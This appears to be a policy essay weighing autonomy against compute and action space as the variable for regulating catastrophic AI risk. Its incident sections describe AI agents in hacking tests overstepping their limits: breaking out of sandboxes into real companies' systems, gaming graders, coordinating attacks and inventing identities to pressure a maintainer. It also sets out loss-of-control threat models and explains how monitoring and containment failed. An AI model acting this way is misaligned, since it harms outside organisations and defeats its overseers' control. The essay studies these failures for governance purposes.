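# Whether autonomy is the right regulatory variable for catastrophic AI risk

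## What it means to regulate by autonomy

Any law on artificial intelligence needs to specify which systems it covers. Rules for the most powerful models have mostly relied on the amount of computation used to train them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025), a position paper from IBM Research, proposes using autonomy instead, meaning the extent to which a system acts without human involvement. Osogami argues that long unsupervised action is what makes possible the worst outcomes that researchers attribute to AI, up to human extinction.

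In one hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and it gives a correct answer. In another, a company tells an AI agent to cut the company's computing costs. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, usually with software tools. This one writes and runs code, opens accounts and moves data for five days while nobody checks its work. A rule that sorts systems by autonomy would cover the agent first and may never cover the chatbot, which only replies. Someone who mainly fears a terrorist with a laboratory would regulate the chatbot first.

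### Triggers, caps and catastrophes

A regulatory variable is the measurable property of a system, a developer or a use that decides which rule applies. For large online platforms in the European Union, the variable is the number of users. A platform with at least 45 million average monthly users there must assess the systemic risks of its service (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). That figure is a trigger, a value at which duties begin. A cap is a value that nobody may exceed, such as the maximum number of actions that Osogami's proposal would let an agent take before a human has to step in. If lawmakers set the value wrong, a trigger makes a harmless developer file reports, while a cap stops harmless work altogether.

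California's SB 53 (2025), reproduced in full in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident to which an advanced model materially contributes. Osogami uses the term to mean extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe, which is far worse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress throughout *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for the smaller disaster does not establish the larger one. California's definition is more practical for comparing regulatory variables, since a legislature has already adopted it and nearly all events that met Osogami's standard would also meet California's.

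The three main routes to such an outcome are misuse, loss of control and accident. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. In loss of control, a system acts against its overseers' wishes and they cannot readily stop or correct it. In an accident, nobody intends harm and people can still intervene, but a system fails somewhere important or its developer handles it carelessly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) adds a fourth source, competition between companies and between states. It is probably better to treat competition as something that makes the other three more likely, because it causes harm by pushing people to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them.

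### Autonomy and the properties close to it

Autonomy is easy to confuse with capability, generality and what a system has access to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as how far the designer lets an agent operate without its user, and shows the difference with an agent whose only tool is a calculator. This agent runs in the background of a user's application and works through large numbers of calculations without asking for input. It is highly autonomous, but its action space, the set of actions it is able and allowed to take, including its tools and access rights, is tiny. The paper contrasts it with an agent that has many tools but pauses to ask for feedback, which is less autonomous but can do far more in the world. A rule based on autonomy alone would restrict the calculator agent before the one with many tools.

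Capability, or how well a system performs, is also distinct from autonomy. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, which is wide for a modern chatbot and very narrow for the calculator agent.

For loss of control, the actions available to a system may matter as much as its autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three features of a system's environment that affect this risk: how critical the systems it interacts with are, what it has access to, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing could start new machines or copy out a model's parameters, while a customer service chatbot without that access could do neither, however long it ran.

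The word "autonomy" covers three quantities that can differ for the same system. Autonomous capability is how long or complex a task the system could complete alone if allowed to. Permitted autonomy is how far the developer or user allows it to act without approval, and observed autonomy is how far it acts without intervention in actual use. A regulator who asks for evidence of one may receive evidence of another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and these show at best what an agent could do alone. A low level of permitted autonomy can also be misleading. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that people who must approve an AI system's recommendations may at some point stop judging them and rubber-stamp them. Observed autonomy is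 then high although permitted autonomy is low.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects to the idea of degrees of autonomy. It argues that the move from a chatbot to an agent is a change of architecture, and that talk of "levels of autonomy" draws regulators' attention to a model's supposed agency and away from the developer's actual decisions about which functions the software may call, which outside services it can reach, and how tightly the developer restricts it. The objection is strong against any law that treats autonomy as a trait of the model, but much weaker against a rule on permitted autonomy and action space, because the developer decides both. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the two as independent settings and notes that compliance rules already apply to both. Some rules restrict the data and systems an agent may reach, and others reserve certain decisions for people.

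Autonomy matters to lawyers because it makes it hard to say who should answer for a breach. Reed and colleagues observe that when a firm uses an agent, the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. Regulation of banks, online platforms and data handling assumes that the people in a firm understand the risks of its activities and can control them. An agent that chooses its own means weakens both assumptions. Whether more autonomous agents are also more likely to cause a catastrophe is a separate question.

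### Five tests for a regulatory variable

Heim and Koessler list six features that make a variable useful for regulating general-purpose AI. California's SB 53 overlaps with their list. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether developers can know before training that the law applies to them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These considerations reduce to five tests for comparing autonomy with other variables.

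1. The variable tracks the risk, so that systems with a higher value are on the whole more dangerous.
2. Regulators can measure it before harm occurs, preferably before release, and someone other than the developer can check the figure.
3. It is hard to game. A developer cannot bring the value down without bringing the danger down as well.
4. Regulators can adjust it as the technology changes.
5. It costs little where there is no danger.

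The fourth test is included because fixed thresholds become outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) finds that the number of models above any fixed compute threshold rises by a larger amount each year, which could overload the regulator and burden developers whose models pose little risk.

No variable does well on all five. Heim and Koessler describe a trade-off between the first two: properties that are easy to measure tend to be crude guides to risk, and better guides, such as a model's tested capabilities, are slow and expensive to establish. They conclude that a crude variable should trigger only light duties, such as notifying the government, and that burdensome requirements need a more precise one. By the same reasoning, a cap needs a very precise variable, because it is about as burdensome a requirement as a law can impose.

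### Training compute, the established alternative

Training compute is the total computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, 50,000 chips would take about a week to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Heim and Koessler estimate that this much computing cost roughly $7 million in 2024.

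Much of the appeal of training compute as a regulatory measure is that anyone can estimate it early and easily. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. For Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, Osogami calculates about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer knows both inputs before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the model. The measure is difficult to game because using less computation with the same methods produces a weaker model. The cost of regulation falls mainly on companies that can afford very large training runs.

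Training compute is weakest on the first test. More computation lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. These correlations are all imperfect, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They want regulators to use it as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, and to choose safety measures based on that examination. It is also unclear whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms get more capability out of each operation, which is a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips bring smaller developers above it, which is a reason to raise it.

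Osogami criticizes the reasoning behind such thresholds. A compute rule relies on a small inductive step. Experience suggests that models trained with up to, say, 10²⁴ FLOP are very safe, so regulators presume that models trained with somewhat more, up to 10²⁵, are safe enough, however developers built them. Osogami's limit on autonomous action relies on the same step, applied to a count of actions instead of FLOP. The presumption is reasonable while models share a basic design and differ mainly in size, but it fails when a new technique produces the same ability with less training compute. It also fails for agents that do much of their reasoning after training, by exploring many possible sequences of steps and keeping the promising ones. Their ability depends heavily on inference compute, the computation a system uses while it runs.

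Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers the rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in run-time compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU trigger, and given 10,000 times the usual run-time compute should perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, far above the trigger (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Ord cautions that many methods of using extra run-time compute reach a plateau, after which more of it is wasted. But by early 2025 developers were already pushing those plateaus further out, and OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

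Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU threshold, the revoked 2023 US executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice all omit run-time compute. California's trigger of 10²⁶ FLOP also omits it, although it does count fine-tuning and other later training. Ansari still regards training compute as a useful first screen for models that may be dangerous, but insufficient without rules for what happens after training.

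### Why counting run-time compute does not solve the problem

The natural fix is to count both training and run-time compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms as a better, though imperfect, guide to capability, and Ord's rule of thumb has the same form. Osogami gives four reasons to doubt that any count of run-time compute will be adequate for advanced agents.

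Scaling laws, which relate computation to performance, are far less settled for run time than for training, and they vary with the search method, the task and the model. Several parties can also run the same agent in parallel without knowing of one another. Because the search is partly random, running more copies raises the chance that one finds the best solution, but also the chance that one finds a loophole that violates a critical constraint. It is also unclear what counts as a single run, since an agent can store its results for itself or another agent to use later. An agent that keeps learning can also train itself to do in one step what used to take a long search.

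The point about learning seems the most damaging. An agent that learns uses less run-time compute as its ability rises, so run-time compute moves in the wrong direction and fails both the first and third tests. The points about parallel copies and single runs are sound, but they are also a problem for Osogami, because anyone who counts autonomous actions has to decide where one sequence ends and which agents' actions belong to it. Osogami concedes having no solution for agents that collaborate by chance.

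Ord raises a different difficulty. Thresholds on training compute regulate dangerous objects, while a threshold that included run-time compute would regulate dangerous uses. Regulating uses is harder, because the same model could fall above or below the threshold depending on who was running it and how. Ord considers a two-part trigger that would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and also those above perhaps 10²⁴ whose developers had trained them to benefit from heavy run-time computation. This would keep the focus on objects, but it would be more complex and have fewer bright lines. Regulating by autonomy runs into the same difficulty, because one model can power both a chatbot and an agent that works for five days, and the difference is largely in how somebody has set them up.

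### A strong claim and a weak claim

Osogami wants to add autonomy to compute rules rather than replace them, and offers the proposal as a baseline for further research. He argues that regulators should go by how autonomously AI systems operate, "regardless of how they are developed", and that sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions "must be prohibited" because nobody can be certain that their risk stays low. He still sees value in training compute as "one component within a broader, multi-faceted regulatory framework".

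The case for regulating by autonomy can rest on a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that whether a system could cause a catastrophe depends more on how far it acts without people than on anything else about it, so the law should sort systems by autonomy first. The weak claim is that autonomy is one useful variable, and that rules which include it cover enough dangers that other rules miss to justify their drawbacks.

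The strong claim, that autonomy is the key variable for catastrophic risk in general, would be defeated by one well-supported route to mass death through a system that only answers questions. SB 53 already names such a route, expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that people can do severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy. Even where the system itself is the danger, they list autonomy as one of several conditions, along with capability, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. A defender could limit the claim to loss of control, which is closer to what Osogami argues. That narrower claim would still be weakened if capability or action space turned out to predict loss of control better, or if a large share of highly autonomous systems proved as harmless as the calculator.

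None of these objections refutes the weak claim. A critic could refute it only by showing that regulators cannot measure autonomy well enough to write a rule around it, that the rule would do more harm than it prevented, or that regulators who already know a system's capability and action space would learn nothing more from its autonomy.

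## How autonomy can lead to loss of control

The argument that autonomy is the key variable for loss of control starts with a person giving a system a goal and letting it choose the intermediate steps. Some of those steps are harmless individually but harmful together, and because the system works alone, people have few chances to notice. If the system also plans well enough, keeping control away from people becomes a useful way to achieve its goal. Autonomy explains only part of this chain, which also depends on how capable the system is, the goal it actually pursues and what it can access.

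### The argument step by step

In the earlier example, a company tells an agent to cut its computing costs and then leaves it alone for five days. The instruction is already dangerous because it leaves out most of what the company cares about, such as keeping its backups. The omission doesn't depend on the agent's autonomy, since a chatbot that only gives advice on costs works from the same incomplete instruction. Researchers call a system misaligned when its actual aim differs from what its overseers want, and the argument for loss of control requires at least slight misalignment.

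An agent that chooses its own intermediate steps is autonomous almost by definition, but its capability determines how far those choices stray from what the company expected. A weak agent may find no better option than deleting temporary files, while a strong one may close accounts, change suppliers and rewrite the company's software.

Whether an agent's harmless actions can combine into a harmful result depends heavily on what it can access. Deleting old copies of a database is a sensible way to save money, and so is moving the live database to a cheaper supplier. But if an agent does both on the same afternoon and the transfer fails, the company loses its records. An agent with access to only the old copies or only the live database could not cause this loss. Human approval offers less protection here than it seems to, because someone who reviews actions one by one might well approve both.

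Longer sequences of actions can also be riskier. If each action independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which is about 0.1 percent after 100 actions and 63 percent after 100,000. This is the simplest argument for limiting the number of unsupervised actions, but it assumes that every action carries some risk. The calculator agent's risk per action is practically zero, so even a large number of actions adds little risk.

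Autonomy matters most in its effect on whether people notice mistakes. At a human checkpoint, a person must review or approve the system's work before it continues. With a checkpoint after the first deletion, someone at the company could ask what had happened to the backups. Without one, the agent may take thousands of further actions that build on the first mistake. A checkpoint offers no protection if the person approves requests without examining them.

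Finally, almost any goal gives a system an incentive to avoid shutdown and gather resources, because it achieves less once someone switches it off and more with extra money, computing power or access. A system that plans far enough ahead can therefore come to do either, although nobody asked it to. The system would have to be very capable, because it must predict what its overseers will do and plan around them, and it would need a goal that extends beyond the current exchange. Autonomy gives it the opportunity to act on the incentive, whereas a closely supervised system could have the same incentive but no such opportunity.

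### Long-term planning, agency and ceded control

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) examine the incentives of long-term planning agents, which are algorithms that produce plans and prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long period. The clearest case comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for good results. If developers build a very capable system to maximise its reward but keep the power to withhold that reward, the surest way for the system to secure it is to take that power away from them. The system then has an incentive to deceive people and remove them from the process, "if it has the opportunity". Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have the same incentive.

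They also argue that testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, because a capable planner that recognises a test has reason to behave well until the test is over. Testers could give it a real chance to escape their control, but then the test itself would be dangerous. They propose that the law should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

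The ban that Cohen and colleagues propose would limit a kind of capability combined with a kind of goal, so it is not quite a proposal to regulate autonomy. It would cover a brilliant planner even if a person had to approve its every action, because a system that deceives well enough could get the approvals, but it would not cover a mediocre agent that runs unattended for months. In a warning published in *Science* the same year, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also combined two factors, attributing the coming risks to "increases in capabilities and autonomy".

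Yoshua Bengio, who signed both articles, went further in a 2025 paper with another group of researchers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* attributes the danger to agency, which combines intelligence, the ability to act in the world and the pursuit of goals. The paper proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would keep the intelligence but have as little as possible of the other two. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. Scientist AI could help human scientists and also serve as a guardrail by estimating whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm.

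The proposal depends on intelligence and goals staying separate. Someone could repeatedly ask such a system which action would best achieve a goal, and write a short program to carry out each answer. The combination would be an agent, even though its most intelligent part only answers questions. A non-agentic design therefore removes one source of danger, a model acquiring its own goals in training, but people can still add autonomy with external software.

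*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper by Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli of the AI platform Hugging Face, makes the most direct claim about autonomy, that risks to people increase as people cede more control to an agent. The four researchers base this on a qualitative review, in which they sort agents into five levels of autonomy and consider the benefits and risks of each level for values such as privacy, safety and accuracy. They ran no experiments and compiled no incident rates. Their results also qualify the main claim, since some risks are present at every level and others may not rise with autonomy at all. The review gives good reasons to expect that safety risks grow as people hand over control, but it cannot show how steeply they grow or whether autonomy predicts them better than capability or access does.

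### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

These works all appeared before there was a large real case to examine. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and a research model that it did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, environments meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products, the standing instructions that models receive in those products, or the second model that reviews risky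 actions. OpenAI leaves out such safeguards in these tests to measure the most that a model can do.

On July 8, some of the agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own commands in 41 worker processes on its production servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They went from controlling a single worker to having that level of access in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

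OpenAI had received several warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the internal software service, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both at about that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the volume of agent activity crashed the service, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, restricted it and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuild. OpenAI reports that its incident-response leaders did not grasp the message board's significance at the time.

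Detection was slow as well. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an intrusion but did not know the source. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On July 20, an alert about other agent activity against OpenAI's own research systems led OpenAI's staff to connect the agents to the intrusion. That was nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and twelve days after they reached the internet.

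OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95 percent of the agents involved. A few agents acted as coordinators. One sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others.

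Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged this but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a compromised account, but these were exceptions. Wijk and colleagues found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

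OpenAI restricted the inquiry to seven questions and to events up to July 13, and could redact what the investigators published. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, because the roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read. Commenters on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong objected that an inquiry on these terms was not independent. However, the main facts do not rest on the inquiry alone, because OpenAI's own report presents them no more favorably.

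The incident supports much of the causal argument. The agents chose their own steps and strayed far from the assignment, and people missed most of their many chances to notice. The evidence on incentives is mixed. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 66 gave access to shared infrastructure or credentials as one of their reasons, which fits the prediction that a system will gather resources as a means to its goal. But the agents showed little sign of self-preservation. Some deliberately ended their own runs, or risked failing their own tasks, to obtain information for the others. They tried hard to fool the automated scorer but rarely tried to deceive people. The loss of control was partial. The agents acted against OpenAI's wishes, and the first attempt to correct them failed within two days, but OpenAI could shut the tests down once its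 staff understood what was happening.

### Similar incidents in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them, about one in 23,500, ended in unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. These six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model. Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that ran the test environments, had mistakenly left internet access open, so the models reached these systems without breaking out of them. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

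The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in its reasoning that it had reached a real company and continued its attack in all four runs. Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. It published the package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it realised that the target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

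*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports a similar case, in which Google's Gemini models broke into three companies' servers in May during a test that Irregular had apparently misconfigured. According to *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Google said the model mistook the sites for part of the test, guessed login details and then stopped each time. Google called this "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, and did not disclose the incident until the *Wall Street Journal* approached the company.

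The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access during a hacking exercise in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

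### What would have prevented the incidents

People who have studied these cases give three main explanations: the agents were gaming the grader, they pursued the assignment too aggressively, or the developers contained them badly. These explanations are compatible, but they suggest regulating different variables.

OpenAI gives most attention to reward hacking, which means gaming the grader. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 tasks, 22 percent of the total, made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task. They did not just submit the flags, because they assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI had not switched on any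 such check, so the agents could have got full marks immediately. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. In both explanations, the agents were trying to get a better grade. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded similar cheating, and that cheating became more common as training went on.

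If this explanation is right, the root of the problem is a misaligned goal, which neither less autonomy nor less capability would have removed. A model can game a grader in a single reply by writing an answer that persuades the grader without being correct, and OpenAI observed reward hacking in far weaker systems a decade ago. Less autonomy or capability would still have limited the damage, because a more closely watched or weaker agent would have been less likely to get from cheating on a test to breaking into another company. Tighter access would have kept the cheating inside the sandbox. The case also resembles what Cohen and colleagues predicted. An impossible task in effect withholds the reward, and the agents responded by trying to take over the process that awarded it, although that process was a program and not a person.

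Autonomy plays a larger part if the explanation is that the agents pursued their assignment too aggressively. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and it found that agents were more likely to join the message board the more reasoning they could do before they had to finish. This is the closest any of these reports comes to measuring how risk changes with autonomy, but extra reasoning also makes a model more capable, so the two effects are hard to separate. AISI likewise concludes that its agents acted as they did to complete the task. Excess zeal is not a full explanation, however, because the agents broke ExploitGym's explicit rule to use only the specified weakness, and many of them worked on problems that did nothing for their own tasks.

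Shorter runs would probably have helped, but a limit on each agent's actions does little if another agent can continue its work. The agent that founded the main message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then organised much of the later work. Human checkpoints would have been more effective than shorter runs if they had covered the right events. A person could not have approved every action of tens of thousands of agents, but could have approved each connection to a new outside system. OpenAI's automated reviewer was not running, but it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs on which OpenAI later tested it. Such a reviewer reduces autonomy only when it refers the decision to a person.

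Anthropic attributes its incidents to poor containment and considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Closing off the internet would have stopped the agents at Anthropic, Google and AISI from reaching real targets by the routes they took. Reducing the models' capability would have made less difference at Anthropic and Google, where the models got in by simple means such as guessing weak passwords. OpenAI's case is harder because its agents obtained internet access without permission. OpenAI has since removed the service they exploited and added further layers of isolation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

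This is a problem for regulating action space instead of autonomy. OpenAI's agents had a small action space on paper, but with enough skill and several days without interruption, they enlarged it themselves. An access limit is reliable only while agents lack the skill or time to get around it, so a regulator who knew only what these agents were allowed to reach would have underestimated the danger.

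Autonomy alone would also have been a poor guide. A person who had to approve each new outside target could have stopped the agents in all of these incidents, which acted for long stretches without approval. But the great majority of agents that caused no trouble also acted without approval for long stretches. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 700 attacked Hugging Face. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI tested how often its models compromise systems outside their task, and adding the software and instructions from its public products cut the rate more than a hundredfold, though that software may also restrict what an agent can do. AISI's figures allow a closer comparison because all seven models had internet access and worked without step-by-step approval. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other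 five models took none in 44. The numbers are small and the runs were not identical, but with autonomy and access roughly equal, most of the difference seems to have come from the model.

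## How autonomy is measured

The seven models in AISI's exercise were equally autonomous only in that none needed approval for each step. They differed in how difficult a task each could finish alone, which is also a kind of autonomy. A law that sorted systems by autonomy would have to specify which kind, because the available measures capture different things and often give conflicting results for the same system.

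The measures can differ widely for the same system, as they do for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On autonomous capability, METR estimated that Opus 4.5, one of the models Claude Code ran on in late 2025, had a 50 percent chance of completing a software task that would take a person nearly five hours. Permitted autonomy was much lower, because the default settings require the user to approve each action. On observed autonomy, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn, measured from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds.

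A rule based on capability would cover this product even for a user who checked every command, but would not cover a mediocre agent that someone leaves running for months. A rule based on permission would treat the default version as nearly harmless, although users can switch the approvals off. A rule based on observed behaviour could identify users who had switched them off, but only after the product was on sale and only if the developer kept the right records.

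### Scales of levels

Three published scales sort agents into five or six levels, and each scale ranks something different.

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, as when a program only displays a reply. At the second, the model selects between paths that a programmer has written. At the third, it selects a tool and the inputs to give it, and at the fourth, it also determines whether the program continues to another step. At the fifth and highest level, the model writes new code and runs it. The paper gives a line of sample code for each level, so a regulator with access to a system's code could often determine its level before release. However, many systems now fall in the highest level, because coding agents routinely write and run new code. Anthropic found that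 software engineering made up nearly half of the tool use it sampled from its business customers.

Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user:

1. As an operator, the user plans the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
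4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action.
5. As an observer, the user can read the agent's logs and press an emergency off switch, but can do nothing else.

An agent's autonomy level depends on how the developer designs it, so the developer can know the level before release. The level may still be a poor measure of how dangerous the agent is. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that earns money by itself with a level 4 agent that can do the same once a user clicks to approve. A safety framework that tests only what agents achieve alone would rate the level 4 agent as safer, although the two pose similar risks.

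Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt a scale for self-driving cars to AI agents. Their levels run from A.0, where a system can act only as its principal (the person or system it works for) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. The system handles more of the work as the levels rise. At A.2 the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control, at A.3 the system needs input only for critical decisions, and at A.4 it works alone in certain circumstances. Terms such as "critical" and "certain circumstances" are vague enough that two honest assessors could disagree about a system's level.

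Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the autonomy of four real systems. They give A.3 to both AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to software tools. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would treat a board-game program like a model that can operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this by also scoring efficacy (a system's power to affect its surroundings), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and generality. AlphaGo scores far lower than Claude on efficacy and generality.

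### One coding agent on three scales

Suppose a software company uses a coding agent that writes and runs commands on a copy of its program. During the day, the agent plans its own work but asks an engineer before running each command. In the evening, the engineer turns off the approvals, leaves the agent a list of bugs to fix and goes home. The model, tools and access stay the same. Under each scale's definitions, the agent has the following levels.

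| Scale | Asks before each command | Runs overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Top level | Top level |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 1 or level 4 | Level 5, or level 4 if it waits for help when stuck |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.2 | A.4 |

The model has the same level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale during the day and in the evening, because it writes and runs new code in both settings and no level refers to an approval prompt. Someone could argue that a model that waits for approval isn't really running its own code, and so should have a lower level during the day. A law that adopted the scale would have to specify whether an approval prompt lowers the level.

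Feng and colleagues' scale does register the change, but the daytime level is ambiguous. The daytime agent could count as level 1 because it carries out nothing until the engineer approves it. But the user of a level 1 agent also does the planning. Here the agent plans and the engineer only says yes or no, which fits the approver role at level 4. A developer that wanted light regulation would argue for level 1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale gives the most intuitive result, a rise of two levels.

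If the engineer also gave the overnight agent the password to the live customer database, the agent's autonomy level would stay the same on all three scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would record the difference under efficacy.

### Task time horizons

The best-known quantitative measure is METR's time horizon, which concerns autonomous capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

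P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of ten hours and a β of 1 would succeed at 80 percent of tasks that take a person two and a half hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and METR states that it is not the length of time an agent can act alone. A legislator could easily confuse the two. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A rule against agents with a horizon above eight hours would therefore not limit how long any agent ran.

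Horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. Using the larger collection, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6, released less than three months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Citing the news site The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

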